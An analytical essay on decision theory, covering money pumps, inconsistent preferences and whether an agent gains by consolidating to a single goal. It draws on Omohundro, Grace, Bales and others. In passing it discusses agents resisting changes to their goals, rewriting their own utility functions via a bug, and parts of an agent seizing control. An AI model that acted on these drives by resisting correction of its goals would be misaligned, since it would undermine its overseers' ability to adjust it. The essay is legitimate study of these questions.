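# What Inconsistent Preferences Cost an Agent, and What It Would Lose by Adopting a Single Goal

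## Inconsistent preferences, money pumps and the two losses to be compared

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and desires affect its choices. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act. Agents are usually people, but economists also include firms, and computer scientists include some machines. The theory places no limits on what an agent may want, except that its preferences must be consistent with one another. An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose things it values. For example, it may pay for something it already had, or spend the afternoon undoing what it did that morning.

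An agent could end such losses by becoming consistent. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued that a machine able to rewrite itself would have a reason to remove all its irrationalities, if doing so took few enough resources, and that this process would eventually lead to the rational agent of economics textbooks. More drastically, an agent could drop all but one of its conflicting goals. It would then stop working against itself, but it might also stop pursuing most of what it used to care about. Whether the change is worthwhile to the agent making it depends on whether it would lose more by keeping its conflicting goals or by giving up all but one.

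### Preferences, utility and the four axioms

An agent prefers one option to another when it finds the first more desirable, or more worth choosing. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. An expected utility maximizer acts as if it always chose the option with the highest expected utility, but it need not represent any of these numbers internally.

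John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a utility function of this kind fits an agent's preferences over gambles if and only if the preferences satisfy four axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets them out, roughly as follows:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, it finds C at least as good as A.
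- Continuity: if B stands between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, it still does so after an equal chance of some third thing replaces part of each.

Preferences are inconsistent, or "incoherent" in much of the literature, if they break at least one of these axioms. Some of the axioms are less secure than others as demands of reason. Someone who cannot say whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty violates completeness, but this looks more like a gap in their preferences than a conflict. Circular preferences, which violate transitivity, plainly conflict, and the loss they can cause is the easiest to see.

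### A penny for the same slice

The best-known illustration is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, on Arbital. A diner prefers onion to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion.

1. The diner is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza. For one penny he can have pineapple instead. He prefers pineapple to mushroom, so he pays.
2. Before the pineapple slice arrives, the waiter offers him onion in its place, free. He prefers onion to pineapple, so he accepts.
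3. The waiter then offers mushroom in place of the onion, also free. He prefers mushroom to onion, so he accepts again.

He now has the slice he started with and one penny less. He liked every trade, but he would have done better by making none of them. No utility function fits his preferences, because onion would need a higher number than pineapple, pineapple a higher one than mushroom, and mushroom a higher one than onion.

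A money pump is a series of trades like this one, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. An agent open to a money pump is called exploitable here. This is narrower than the ordinary sense of the word, which also covers a person who pays a forged invoice or gives in to a threat. A perfectly consistent agent with the same false belief or under the same pressure could lose just as much.

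An obvious objection is that the diner would foresee the loss. Gustafsson concedes this for the simple version in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). A diner who knows all three offers in advance can reason backwards. He will certainly take the last swap, so accepting onion means ending up with mushroom, and he would rather keep the pineapple. He therefore pays a penny for the pineapple, which he wanted, and stops there.

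But Gustafsson also gives a version that works against an agent with foresight. The diner has the mushroom slice, and the waiter offers to let him keep it for a penny and make no further offers. If he declines, the waiter will offer to swap it for onion, and if he declines that too, for pineapple. He would accept the pineapple, so at the onion offer he is choosing between onion and pineapple, and he would take the onion. His first choice is therefore between onion and mushroom less a penny. He prefers mushroom to onion by more than a penny, so he pays to keep a slice he already had. He could have kept both the slice and the penny by refusing all three offers, but he can predict that he won't. If small, equal changes in his wealth don't alter his preferences, a longer version takes over a million dollars from him.

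A trader can exploit violations of independence as well as circular preferences. Many people prefer a certain million dollars to a 90% chance of five million, yet prefer a 45% chance of five million to a 50% chance of one million. This pattern, the Allais paradox, violates independence because the second choice is the first with a coin toss added before it. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that determines whether such a person gets the certain million or the 90% chance of five million if they win the toss. Before the toss, they pay a penny to move the switch to the five-million gamble. If they win the toss, they pay another penny to move it back to the certain million.

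Gustafsson argues that there are compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but he finds only something close to one for continuity. The related Dutch book arguments, which use sets of bets that guarantee a loss, concern an agent's probabilities. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that they put no constraint on preferences.

### Three sources of loss

The inconsistency loss is what an agent forgoes, judged by its present values, because its preferences conflict. A trader exploiting the agent with a money pump is only one possible cause.

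Most writers begin with losses caused by a trader. Gustafsson describes a dean who has three contracts to offer: a full professorship at 5,000 dollars, an associate professorship at 5,500 and an assistant professorship at 6,000. The candidate prefers each contract to the next and the last to the first, and pays the dean 20 dollars per swap. After three swaps the candidate holds the original contract and is 60 dollars poorer, and the dean can offer another swap. The trader gains from the agent's loss and so has a reason to look for such cycles. *Agency and Coherence* contrasts this with a lifeless environment, where the circumstances that produce a loss arise only by chance. But the trader has to find the inconsistency, control something the agent wants, and keep trading without the agent catching on. The stories of the dean and the waiter assume all of this, so they show that a loss is possible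 but not how large it usually is.

An agent with internal conflicts can waste resources even when no trader exploits it. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, compares this conflict to two people who want to go to different places and keep taking the wheel from each other. It also compares it to a company that cycles through three chief executives, one of whom expands into textiles while the next cuts everything outside the core business. Each driver and each executive may have consistent preferences, and the waste appears only at the level of the car or the company. This is presumably what Omohundro meant when he remarked that global irrationality often comes from a conflict between local rationalities.

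The same can happen between one person's earlier and later selves. In an example of Yudkowsky's, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades all eight apples for two oranges, then sells one orange for two apples and another for three. She ends with one orange and five apples, three fewer than she started with, because she first treated an orange as worth four apples and later as worth two or three. Her trading partners may never have met or planned to exploit her.

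An agent with circular preferences can also waste resources with nobody else involved. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, describes someone who prefers being in San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. He drives round the bay and ends up where he began, having used up time and fuel that nobody else gains. Yudkowsky suggests reading the diner's penny the same way, as the time it takes to move the slices around. On that reading, nobody else gains what the diner loses, so the loss can't be dismissed as a harmless transfer.

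Omohundro's other example is less convincing. A bird mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours a day for a month. He describes this as a vulnerability in the bird's preferences, but the bird seems to have been wrong about what was in the bumper. Better eyesight would have corrected the mistake without changing its preferences, so futile loops don't always result from inconsistent preferences.

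The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. Refusing all offers from strangers protects an agent from the dean but doesn't stop it from driving round the bay.

### What consolidation is

An inconsistent agent will not necessarily do anything about its losses. AI Impacts lists four conditions that must hold first: the agent can detect the inconsistency, the likely loss is big enough to be worth its attention, the prospect of loss motivates it to become more consistent, and it can change its own preferences. Even if all four hold, the agent can choose among remedies that differ greatly in how much of its values they preserve.

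Alice might adopt a rule of never selling an orange for fewer apples than she paid for it. This would be a partial repair, which is a change of policy or of a few preferences that stops particular losses and leaves the agent's other values alone. The diner also makes a partial repair when he resolves not to pay for any trade that leads back to his own slice.

Or she might settle on a single rate for every trade, say three apples to the orange. If she does the same for strawberries, plums and everything else she cares about, she has a compromise utility function, which gives each of her present values a fixed weight. Grace expects agents that change their preferences because of such losses to end up with something like this. A creature that used to be indifferent about trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will more probably come to value a red ball at exactly twelve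 blue ones than develop an unrelated desire, such as to ride a dolphin.

Consolidation is a different step, in which an agent replaces several conflicting values with one fixed goal. After consolidation, Alice might care only about apples, in which case she would trade all her oranges, strawberries and plums for as many apples as she could get.

The four axioms don't require an agent to have a single goal. An agent that counts an apple as 1, an orange as 2 and a plum as 0.5 is an expected utility maximizer that cares about three kinds of fruit. As Arbital stresses, at least six consistent rankings of the diner's three toppings would have saved his penny, and the argument gives no reason to choose one of them over the others. The losses from inconsistency are therefore a reason to do something about it, but not by themselves a reason to consolidate. The size of the problem depends on the residual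 inconsistency loss, which is the loss that remains after easy partial repairs.

### The consolidation loss and the retained share

An agent's consolidated successor is the same agent after it has adopted a single goal. The consolidation loss is the value the agent forgoes, by its present standards, because its successor pursues only that goal. The retained share is the fraction of value, by the same standards, that the successor would still produce from the same resources.

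Expressing one utility as a fraction of another requires a zero point, and utility functions do not have a fixed one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone ranks three holidays, with Amsterdam lowest, Cardiff highest, and Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The numbers 0, 0.75 and 1 represent these preferences, and so do 1, 4 and 5. Dividing Bangkok's number by Cardiff's gives 0.75 on the first scale and 0.8 on the second. If Amsterdam's number is first subtracted from both, the result is 0.75 on either scale.

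The retained share needs a fixed starting point in the same way, and a natural one is the outcome in which the resources do nothing at all. Let Z be the value of that outcome. Let F be the value of what the agent would achieve for all its present values if none of its effort went to waste, N the value of what it achieves with its conflicts as they are, and S the value of what the consolidated successor achieves. The agent's present values set all four numbers. Then:

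- inconsistency loss = F − N
- consolidation loss = F − S
- retained share = (S − Z) / (F − Z)

Suppose, for illustration, that Z is 0 and F is 100. If an agent's conflicts waste 5, then N is 95 and the inconsistency loss is 5. If its single-minded successor would produce 40, the retained share is 0.4 and the consolidation loss is 60, so the agent should put up with its conflicts. If the conflicts instead wasted 70, N would be 30. The agent should then consolidate if the successor would still produce 40, unless some milder remedy would produce more.

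The retained share can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books through an accident or an arsonist's suggestion. By the book lover's standards, the changed agent is worse than one that does nothing, so the share is negative.

### By its own lights

Both losses are measured by the values the agent holds before the change. This is the usual way to measure the inconsistency loss. Omohundro counts a system as exploited when it loses resources without compensating benefit "according to its own values", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the victim of a money pump as worse off by the victim's own standards.

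The size of the consolidation loss depends almost entirely on whether we judge it by the agent's old preferences or its new ones. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on legal moves and wins. The agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The future is now perfect by the new function, but by the old one the agent has thrown away its reason to play chess. If we measured the loss by the new function, consolidating onto any sufficiently easy goal would count as a success.

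Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reaches a similar result and cites Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Such a machine would change its utility function only if the change were useful according to its current one.

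These results concern agents that start with a utility function. An agent with inconsistent preferences has no utility function that covers all its choices, so the theorems do not predict what it will do with its goals, but the method of scoring still applies.

That method leaves the comparison open, because it can favor some changes of goals. Omohundro describes one such case, which he credits to Carl Shulman. An agent may gain by giving itself a real desire for revenge, even at a loss to itself, and letting others know, because the threat then deters them. The change serves the agent's old values, and consolidating its goals could in principle do so too.

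### Can an inconsistent agent keep score?

Grace has raised a difficulty with the scoring itself. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and one dollar, and also between an apple and two dollars. If it starts with two dollars, it will swap them for an apple, and then swap the apple for one dollar. Neither swap made things worse by its own preferences, yet it has lost a dollar. If it makes the swaps in reverse, it gains a dollar without counting itself any better off. So it is indifferent to gaining or losing a dollar and, since apples trade for dollars, to gaining or losing an apple. On a plane of apples and dollars, each exchange rate is a direction in which the agent is indifferent to moving, and two directions that are not parallel are enough to reach every point. The indifference can also spread to other goods. If a loaf of bread is worth two dollars, it is worth one apple at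 one rate and two at the other. A single conflict of this sort could lead an agent, through a series of swaps, to be indifferent between all outcomes.

This undercuts the lesson of the pizza example. The diner is supposed to regret losing the penny, but he lost it through a series of trades he liked, so he might as well infer that losing it was good. If his standards rank nothing, they give him no more reason to become consistent than to become less so, and neither of the two losses has a size. Grace does not think people are in this position. Slightly inconsistent people do not seem to regard themselves as indifferent between everything, and they seem to her to grow more consistent over time. She also allows that a conflict might affect only one part of an agent's preferences, though she has not worked out when it would.

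A natural reply is that the diner can look back over all three trades and see that he has the same slice he started with and less money, a comparison that isn't circular. This is a plausible description of what people do, but it isn't a proof, because it assumes that this one comparison should override the other three, and Grace asked why it should.

Any comparison of the two losses therefore assumes that much of the agent's ranking is stable enough to measure them. The diner whose preferences over toppings go in circles still prefers more money to less when nothing else changes, and would still rather eat than go hungry, however the waiter arranges the offers. When an agent's conflicts are limited to matters like toppings, we can use its other preferences to measure what it loses through them. The assumption is weakest when the conflict involves the values that the agent would discard by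 adopting a single goal. An agent that cannot decide how much its friendships matter compared with its work can give at most a range for what it would lose by giving up its friends.

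## The case that a capable agent gains by consolidating

An agent that tolerates an inconsistency loses resources each time the same situation comes up, whereas repairing it uses resources only once. If the agent is long-lived and can change itself easily, the repair will usually use less than the inconsistency would waste. Omohundro's account of self-improving machines rests largely on this comparison.

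### A recurring loss and a single repair

The driver who circles San Francisco Bay wastes fuel even if nobody exploits him, and traders have a reason to look for people like him to exploit. Omohundro regards their search as a pressure towards rationality. Competing species similarly exploit an animal's mistakes, and natural selection tends to remove the behaviour that lets them.

Both pressures act only on weaknesses that a competitor is already exploiting. In a 2007 talk, *Self-Improving AI*, Omohundro uses this to explain why people choose well in situations that came up often in their evolutionary past but make systematic mistakes in unfamiliar ones, where no rival has yet exploited those mistakes. A machine that can inspect its own program can instead search for every vulnerability that anyone might ever exploit and remove them all in advance.

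Suppose a circular preference costs an agent $1 a day and removing it costs $50. The agent breaks even after fifty days and is $3,600 ahead after ten years. Removing a weakness may be worthwhile even if nobody has found it yet. If there is a 1% chance that a trader will discover another circle and take $10,000, the expected loss is $100, so a $50 repair is still worthwhile. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, makes the same point about efficiency in general. An agent spends resources on an improvement once and benefits for the rest of its life, so it does best to improve early.

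An agent could also remove all its circular preferences at once by giving every outcome a number and choosing the outcome with the highest number. Omohundro holds that storing preferences this way takes a system few resources. The method requires the agent to compare every pair of outcomes, which he thinks is reasonable because circumstances might force it to choose between any two. That seems too quick, because someone forced to choose between more literacy and longer lives will choose, but may still not think that either is better.

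### What the repair costs

Omohundro concludes that the agent has an incentive to remove all its irrationalities, but only "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". Removing some of them requires a lot of resources.

Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, estimates the computation needed to find the best possible action. If an agent must plan over N moments, with S possible sensations and A possible actions at each, a straightforward calculation takes on the order of N × S^N × A^N steps. With ten of each, that comes to 10^21 steps, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second about 30,000 years. Planning one moment further ahead would take more than a hundred times as long. Real agents therefore have to estimate the value of their options roughly, which will sometimes lead them to contradict themselves. Omohundro expects agents to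 come closer to full rationality as they acquire more computing power, but does not predict when they will reach it.

A repair could also go wrong. Omohundro warns that a self-modification that subtly alters an agent's goals could make it behave badly, by its current standards, for its entire future. He expects a machine to study itself and write its goals down explicitly before changing anything. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) doubts that this precaution would be enough. People have no reliable way to make sure that an AI more capable than themselves shares their goals, and an AI that builds an improved successor faces the same problem, so it may end up with a powerful competitor. This objection is stronger against a complete redesign than against a small repair, because an agent that only stops itself from driving round the bay doesn't create a competitor.

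The agent must also be able to see that it has a problem. *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* objects that Omohundro's argument assumes an AI that is already sufficiently rational. An agent that doesn't connect this morning's trade with this afternoon's won't recognize a recurring loss, however large, and so can't weigh it against the effort of fixing its preferences. The argument is therefore strongest for an agent that is already fairly consistent, which has less to fix.

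### Three routes to consistency

An agent may become more consistent even if it never repairs itself. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, distinguishes three routes:

1. The agent has an incentive to reform its own conflicting preferences.
2. Whatever produces the agent, whether a designer or a selection process that rewards success, has an incentive to make it more consistent.
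3. Consistent agents have some advantage when they compete with inconsistent ones.

She was answering an objection from the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who had pointed out that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A creature that lies on the ground twitching is a maximizer if its utility function assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. If every agent already counts as consistent, none of them needs to change to become consistent.

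Grace replies that we have to look at what produces the behaviour. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. The first couple are happy to sit and talk. The second are stuck because one of them wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same to an observer across the street, but the second couple have a reason to settle their argument and drive off.

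Her main example is Assistant-Bot, a program that shops for its owner. It offers to buy a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It then agrees to upgrade to a 7-dollar membership that is the same but adds morning classes. Then it accepts a discount of 1 dollar a week for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays 6 dollars a week, which is 52 dollars a year more than the basic membership, and can't go to the morning classes that were the reason for the upgrade.

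If Assistant-Bot wanted exactly this sequence of purchases, or simply likes agreeing to things, it has made no mistake. But suppose it wants its owner to have a membership, a better membership, and more money, and weighs these wants differently in different comparisons. Then it is giving away money for nothing, and since it prefers money to nothing, it has a reason to change its policy. Grace thinks the natural way to do so is to change the preferences behind it. The example persuasively shows that some change is needed, but the change could be small. Assistant-Bot would avoid this loss if it compared each new offer with the first one as well as the previous one, and it would still want everything it wanted before.

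Omohundro's discussion of Israel's Iron Dome missile defence system illustrates the second route. When he wrote, each interception took two missiles costing 50,000 dollars apiece, while the incoming rockets might cost a few hundred dollars and land harmlessly in a field. The control system therefore had to weigh the expected damage against 100,000 dollars. If it spent this sum to prevent an expected 20,000 dollars of damage in one town but declined to spend it to prevent 500,000 dollars of damage in another, the same money could have prevented far more damage. With lives at stake, the designers would be strongly motivated to correct the fault.

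However, the designers do this for their own reasons, which can also lead them to change an agent that has no inconsistency. Grace describes an AI that consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays. After its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, the AI buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI has done nothing wrong by its own standards, but the owner will want to change it. Similarly, if competition bankrupts inconsistent agents and consistent ones take their place, the population becomes more consistent without any agent having gained by changing. Pressure from makers and competitors may therefore help predict what agents will be like, but only self-reform bears directly on whether consolidation is worthwhile by the agent's own standards.

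Grace mostly discusses self-reform, and says she has not thought the other two routes through. She also does not claim to know how strong the pressure towards consistency is. Hundreds of thousands of years of evolution have not stopped people from making the choices in the Allais paradox, which suggests that the pressure on humans has been weak. But she notes that this may be a poor guide to machines, since computers have quickly managed things that took people hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. Other pressures may also have worked against consistency. For example, if hypocrisy benefits social animals, evolution may have favoured people who say one thing and do another.

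### Human-Alice and werewolf-Alice

Neither Omohundro nor Grace argues that a consistent agent would have only one goal. Rob Bensinger, who writes about risks from AI, comes closer. He imagines a woman named Alice (not the fruit trader) who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human-Alice and werewolf-Alice have very different goals. Once human-Alice is strong enough, she will want to chain up the werewolf, cure herself, or brainwash the werewolf into serving her goals.

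Bensinger compares an agent whose goals change over time to a group of agents who exist at the same time and fight over resources. When the members of such a group are strong enough and have enough options, the strongest will tend to seize control from the others to get everything it wants. The two Alices can fight even though they can't meet. If human-Alice keeps turning on a switch that werewolf-Alice keeps turning off, both use up effort and the switch ends up where it started.

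An agent in this position doesn't need a stable goal to work towards having one. Each time-slice of Alice, meaning Alice at one particular moment, would do best by its current goals if those goals never changed again. This is true of Alice on the first of the month and of the werewolf at the full moon. Every slice can therefore see a benefit in stability, though the slices disagree about whose goal should be the stable one.

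This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because although human-Alice wants her own goals to be permanent, she may well prefer alternating monthly to being a werewolf forever. Unless she is confident of winning, she has reason to risk a permanent settlement only if alternating wastes a great deal. (Bensinger allows that the two might instead compromise by merging their goals.) To judge whether she should take the risk, we need to estimate how much the fight wastes.

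### What a fight between two equal parts costs

The Tullock contest, named after Gordon Tullock and often applied to lobbying, is a standard economic model for fights of this kind. Two sides compete for a prize. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, and neither side gets its money back.

Suppose that two parts of an agent compete for a resource worth 100 to whichever of them gets it. If the first spends x and the second spends y, the first can expect to gain

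100 × x / (x + y) − x

It should keep increasing its spending until one more unit adds exactly one unit to its expected winnings. Taking the derivative with respect to x gives the condition

100 × y / (x + y)² = 1

The second part faces the same problem with x and y exchanged, so its condition is

100 × x / (x + y)² = 1

Both conditions can hold only if x and y are equal. Putting x in place of y gives 100x / 4x² = 1, so x = 25. Each part spends 25, and together they use up 50 of the 100 at stake. Each has an even chance of winning, the same as if neither had spent anything.

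Neither part can do better by changing only its own spending. Each has an even chance of winning 100 and spends 25, so its expected gain is 25. If one part cut its spending to 10, its chance of winning would fall to 10/35 and its expected gain to about 19. If it raised its spending to 40, it would win more often, but its expected gain would fall to about 22. An informal promise to spend less wouldn't last. If both parts spent only 10, each could expect to gain 40, but either could raise that to about 47 by secretly spending 22.

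The figure of one half depends on the assumptions, and changing some of them reduces the waste a good deal. In *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest*, Milchtaich and Zahojay (2023) show that when each side attaches some weight r to the other's success, each spends (1 − r)/4 of the prize, so the waste falls as the parts care more about each other and disappears when r reaches 1. They also consider contests in which each extra unit of influence takes more spending than the last. In *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013) examine contests between players who differ in strength, in how much they want the prize, or in bargaining power. The method above also gives how much each part spends when one is four times as effective as its opponent, and when there are three equal parts.

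| The contest | Each part spends | Total wasted, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal parts, indifferent to each other | 25 | 50 |
| Each values the other's success half as much as its own | 12.5 | 25 |
| Doubling a part's influence costs four times as much | 12.5 | 25 |
| One part gets four times as much influence for the same spending | 16 | 32 |
| Three equal parts, indifferent to one another | 22 | 67 |
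| Each dislikes the other's success as much as it likes its own | 50 | 100 |

The first row probably overstates what most inconsistent agents lose. For someone torn between working late and seeing friends, success at one usually helps somewhat with the other, since going out costs money and a lonely person may work badly. The diner whose preferences over toppings run in a circle doesn't have opposing sides spending money to defeat each other. The model fits an agent like Alice much better, because her two sides have opposed aims, plan ahead and act against each other.

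### From ending the fight to having one goal

For Alice, the case for a permanent settlement is quite strong. While her two sides keep fighting, each can expect to gain 25. Suppose they could instead consolidate by tossing a coin and giving the winner permanent control. Each would have an even chance of the whole 100 and would spend nothing, so each could expect to gain 50. Both sides should accept the toss by their own standards, even though one of them is bound to lose everything.

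However, if they split the resource, each would also get 50. The coin toss is as good as the split only if a part gets twice as much value from twice as many resources. But most goals give diminishing returns. If the value a part gets grows with the square root of its resources, half the resource is worth about 71 to it, while an even chance of the whole is still worth 50. Both parts would then prefer the split.

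To get from "stop fighting" to "adopt one goal", we therefore need a further premise, most plausibly that the parts can't enforce a split. Human-Alice would have to keep her side of the bargain every month and rely on the werewolf to keep his, whereas a cure for lycanthropy needs to work only once. On this view, an agent would consolidate because it can't trust its later selves to keep a less final arrangement. But the coin toss needs enforcing too, because the loser has to accept the result and has nothing further to lose by refusing.

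If the losing part won't accept consolidation, the parts have to fight for permanent control, and the fight may use up as much as consolidation was supposed to save. Suppose the resource yields 100 a year for ten years. Permanent control is then worth 1,000, so in the same model each part spends 250 trying to win it. The total is 500, the same as for ten annual fights. The agent gains from conquest only if one part is much stronger than the other or can win with little effort, for instance by acting while the other is asleep. Even then, the gain goes to the winning part. The werewolf's goals were also among Alice's values, and if we count them, the werewolf's loss is part of her consolidation loss.

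The agents in Omohundro's own examples have more than one goal. One is a robot that should play both chess and checkers and sometimes has to choose between them. He proposes a utility function that weights the two games, so the robot chooses consistently and still plays both. The Iron Dome controller also weighs damage against cost. The philosopher Adam Bales disputes even the earlier step, from avoiding exploitation to maximizing expected utility. But even if we grant that step, it only gives us an agent that weighs its goals consistently, and such an agent can still have several goals.

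Omohundro's reasoning about goals also counts against dropping any of them. He argues that a robot that cares only about chess would resist anyone who tried to make it care about checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. By the same reasoning, a robot that cares about both games would resist losing its interest in checkers, because it would judge the change by its present utility function, which gives a low score to a future without checkers.

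One exception he mentions is that a system might delete parts of its utility function to save space if the function took up a significant amount of memory. He thinks this is fairly unlikely, and the system would delete only the parts it didn't expect to use. The robot would have a reason to forget about checkers only if it expected never to get the chance to play.

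## The case that consolidation costs more than it saves

An agent can become consistent without dropping any of its goals, but even that takes effort. Adam Bales argues that the drawbacks of complete consistency probably outweigh its benefits for an agent. If he is right, consolidation looks even worse, because the agent also gives up some of its goals.

Bales was responding to the prediction that advanced AI systems won't be exploitable, because developers will work hard to make them competent and being exploitable makes a system less competent. He accepts that this work will probably make them less exploitable, but he doubts that it will remove every weakness, because at some point fixing the next one will take more effort than it is worth.

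### What immunity to money pumps is worth

A weakness that nobody exploits does no harm. To exploit it, a trader has to find it, control the right goods, and want to take advantage of it. If an AI has circular preferences about a rare mineral, for example, only someone with access to the mineral can profit from them.

A money pump requires all of these conditions at once. Suppose a trader has a 20% chance of learning of a circular preference, a 50% chance of wanting to exploit it if they do, and a 10% chance of then having the goods. The chance of a money pump is then 1%, the same as in the earlier example, where a $50 repair prevented an expected loss of $100.

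But the repair doesn't protect the agent from fraud or threats. Bales points out that people usually take advantage of one another through these, or through economic power or better knowledge of the market. Traders who can't run a money pump may try one of these methods instead. If half of them take the same amount by fraud, the repair saves $50 rather than $100, and the agent only breaks even.

The calculation could also favor consolidation. Bales leaves open whether AIs would exploit each other more than people do, and mentions that an adversary might get hold of an AI's source code. A trader who could read the AI's preferences from its code would not have to discover them by trial and error. If the 20% in the example rose to 100%, the expected loss would be $500.

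A more serious gap is that Bales is mostly concerned with losses to an exploiter. He acknowledges that events can lead an agent through a losing series of choices without an exploiter, but he thinks this justifies protecting only against series likely to arise naturally. That seems right for the driver who circles San Francisco Bay. It is less reassuring for human-Alice and the werewolf, who can ruin themselves without an outside trader and might waste half of whatever they fight over. So Bales's argument is strong against removing every theoretical weakness, but much weaker against ending an active internal conflict.

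### What the repair costs

Time spent making an AI consistent can't be spent on other improvements. Developers who spend a month removing an AI's circular preferences could have spent it teaching the AI about finance, which might protect it from better-informed investors. Bales allows that this tradeoff could disappear if developers had the capacity to make every improvement, but he notes that we may never reach that point.

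Consistency also takes computation. Omohundro's estimate of 30,000 years was for an agent that explicitly calculates the value of every plan. Some researchers argue that merely acting as if it had done this calculation would be no easier for the agent, because any mechanism that reliably produces the right choices must somehow have solved the same problem. Bales doesn't think this is decisive, since an agent could describe the world more coarsely, approximate the best choice, or aim for consistency only in situations it is likely to meet. However, an agent that uses a coarser description can't respond to the details that description leaves out.

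Consolidation might save some computation. If Alice the fruit trader cared only about apples, she would never have to work out how many plums an orange is worth. But she would still have to predict which trades lead to the most apples, and in Omohundro's formula planning is so slow because of the number of possible futures, not the number of goals.

Bales also suggests that greater intelligence could make consistency harder. A more intelligent agent notices more differences between outcomes and can form preferences about them, so it has more preferences that might conflict. He cites the observation that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, though he doesn't consider it decisive. An agent could remove such conflicts by caring about fewer differences, but it would then ignore some that matter by its present standards.

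### A successor that pays for the wrong thing

Bales's remaining cost applies most directly to consolidation. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and designs a successor with consistent preferences. The successor must lack at least one of these preferences. Suppose it keeps the first two but prefers A to C.

If the successor has C and someone offers to swap it for A for a $10 fee, the successor may well pay. The original AI prefers C to A, so it would have refused the swap even if it were free. From the original AI's point of view, the successor would be paying $10 to make things worse.

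Bales assumes that the original AI cares about outcomes no matter who brings them about. For example, an AI that wants a forest to survive has reason to worry about a successor that would cut it down. But an AI that only wants to avoid cutting down trees itself might not care what its successor does, and Bales says his argument doesn't apply to agents of that kind.

The example doesn't show how large the cost is. Suppose the original AI would pay up to $5 to have C rather than A. By that preference, the successor's purchase is a loss of $15. If the AI had kept its circular preferences, a trader charging $1 per swap could take $3 per cycle, so five cycles would lose the AI as much as the successor's purchase did. The original AI could keep losing money after that, while the successor stops trading once it has A. So the repair is worthwhile if a persistent trader is around, and probably not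 otherwise.

It is also unclear whether the original AI should regard the purchase as a loss. It prefers C to A when it compares them directly, but it also prefers A to B and B to C, and together these two preferences support the successor's choice. Grace's difficulty about keeping score arises here too. The AI could reduce the problem by giving up its weakest preference. If it would pay $100 for A over B, $100 for B over C, but only $5 for C over A, it would lose little by giving up its preference for C over A.

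Consolidation doesn't let the agent be so selective. An Alice who cared only about apples would give up even an evening with her friends for one more apple. Her earlier self would regard nearly all of her trades the way Bales's AI regards its successor's purchase, and those trades would involve her strongest preferences as well as her weakest.

### Company boards and democracies

Bales offers some indirect evidence that inconsistency is tolerable. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when every director is consistent. Companies compete ruthlessly, so if majority voting were a bad way to make decisions, we might expect them to have eliminated it.

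Suppose a board of three has some spare cash, and the directors rank the options as follows:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Expand | Repay debt | Pay a dividend |
| Treasurer | Repay debt | Pay a dividend | Expand |
| Founder | Pay a dividend | Expand | Repay debt |

The chair and the founder prefer expanding to repaying debt. The chair and the treasurer prefer repaying debt to paying a dividend. The treasurer and the founder prefer paying a dividend to expanding. Each preference has a two-to-one majority, so the board's preferences form a cycle.

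A democracy's preferences can similarly form a cycle over time. One government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X. Foreign competitors might be expected to take advantage of this. Bales infers that being exploitable does little harm in practice, that voting has benefits that make up for the harm, or both.

Boards and democracies might survive for other reasons. Boards might rarely be inconsistent, even if inconsistency does them a lot of harm when it happens. Three directors who each ranked three options at random would produce a circle only one time in eighteen, and directors of the same company probably agree more often than they would by chance. Democracies might survive because no party trusts any other with permanent power. That gives the parties a reason to keep voting, but it doesn't show that the country loses little by voting. Bales himself says that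 we can't learn anything very concrete from these examples.

Consolidation would resemble a board guaranteeing consistency by letting the founder make every decision. The company would never cycle among the same options, but it would ignore everything that only the chair and the treasurer care about. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a general result of this kind. Suppose there are at least three options, and a voting rule always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and compares any two options using only the voters' rankings of those two. Then one voter's preferences must always prevail.

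A rule can avoid this result if it accounts for how strongly voters feel. Such a rule is hard to use on a board because directors may exaggerate. A single agent may find it easier to compare the strength of its own values. If so, it can adopt a compromise utility function instead of ranking its options by one value alone.

### Would an agent take the pill?

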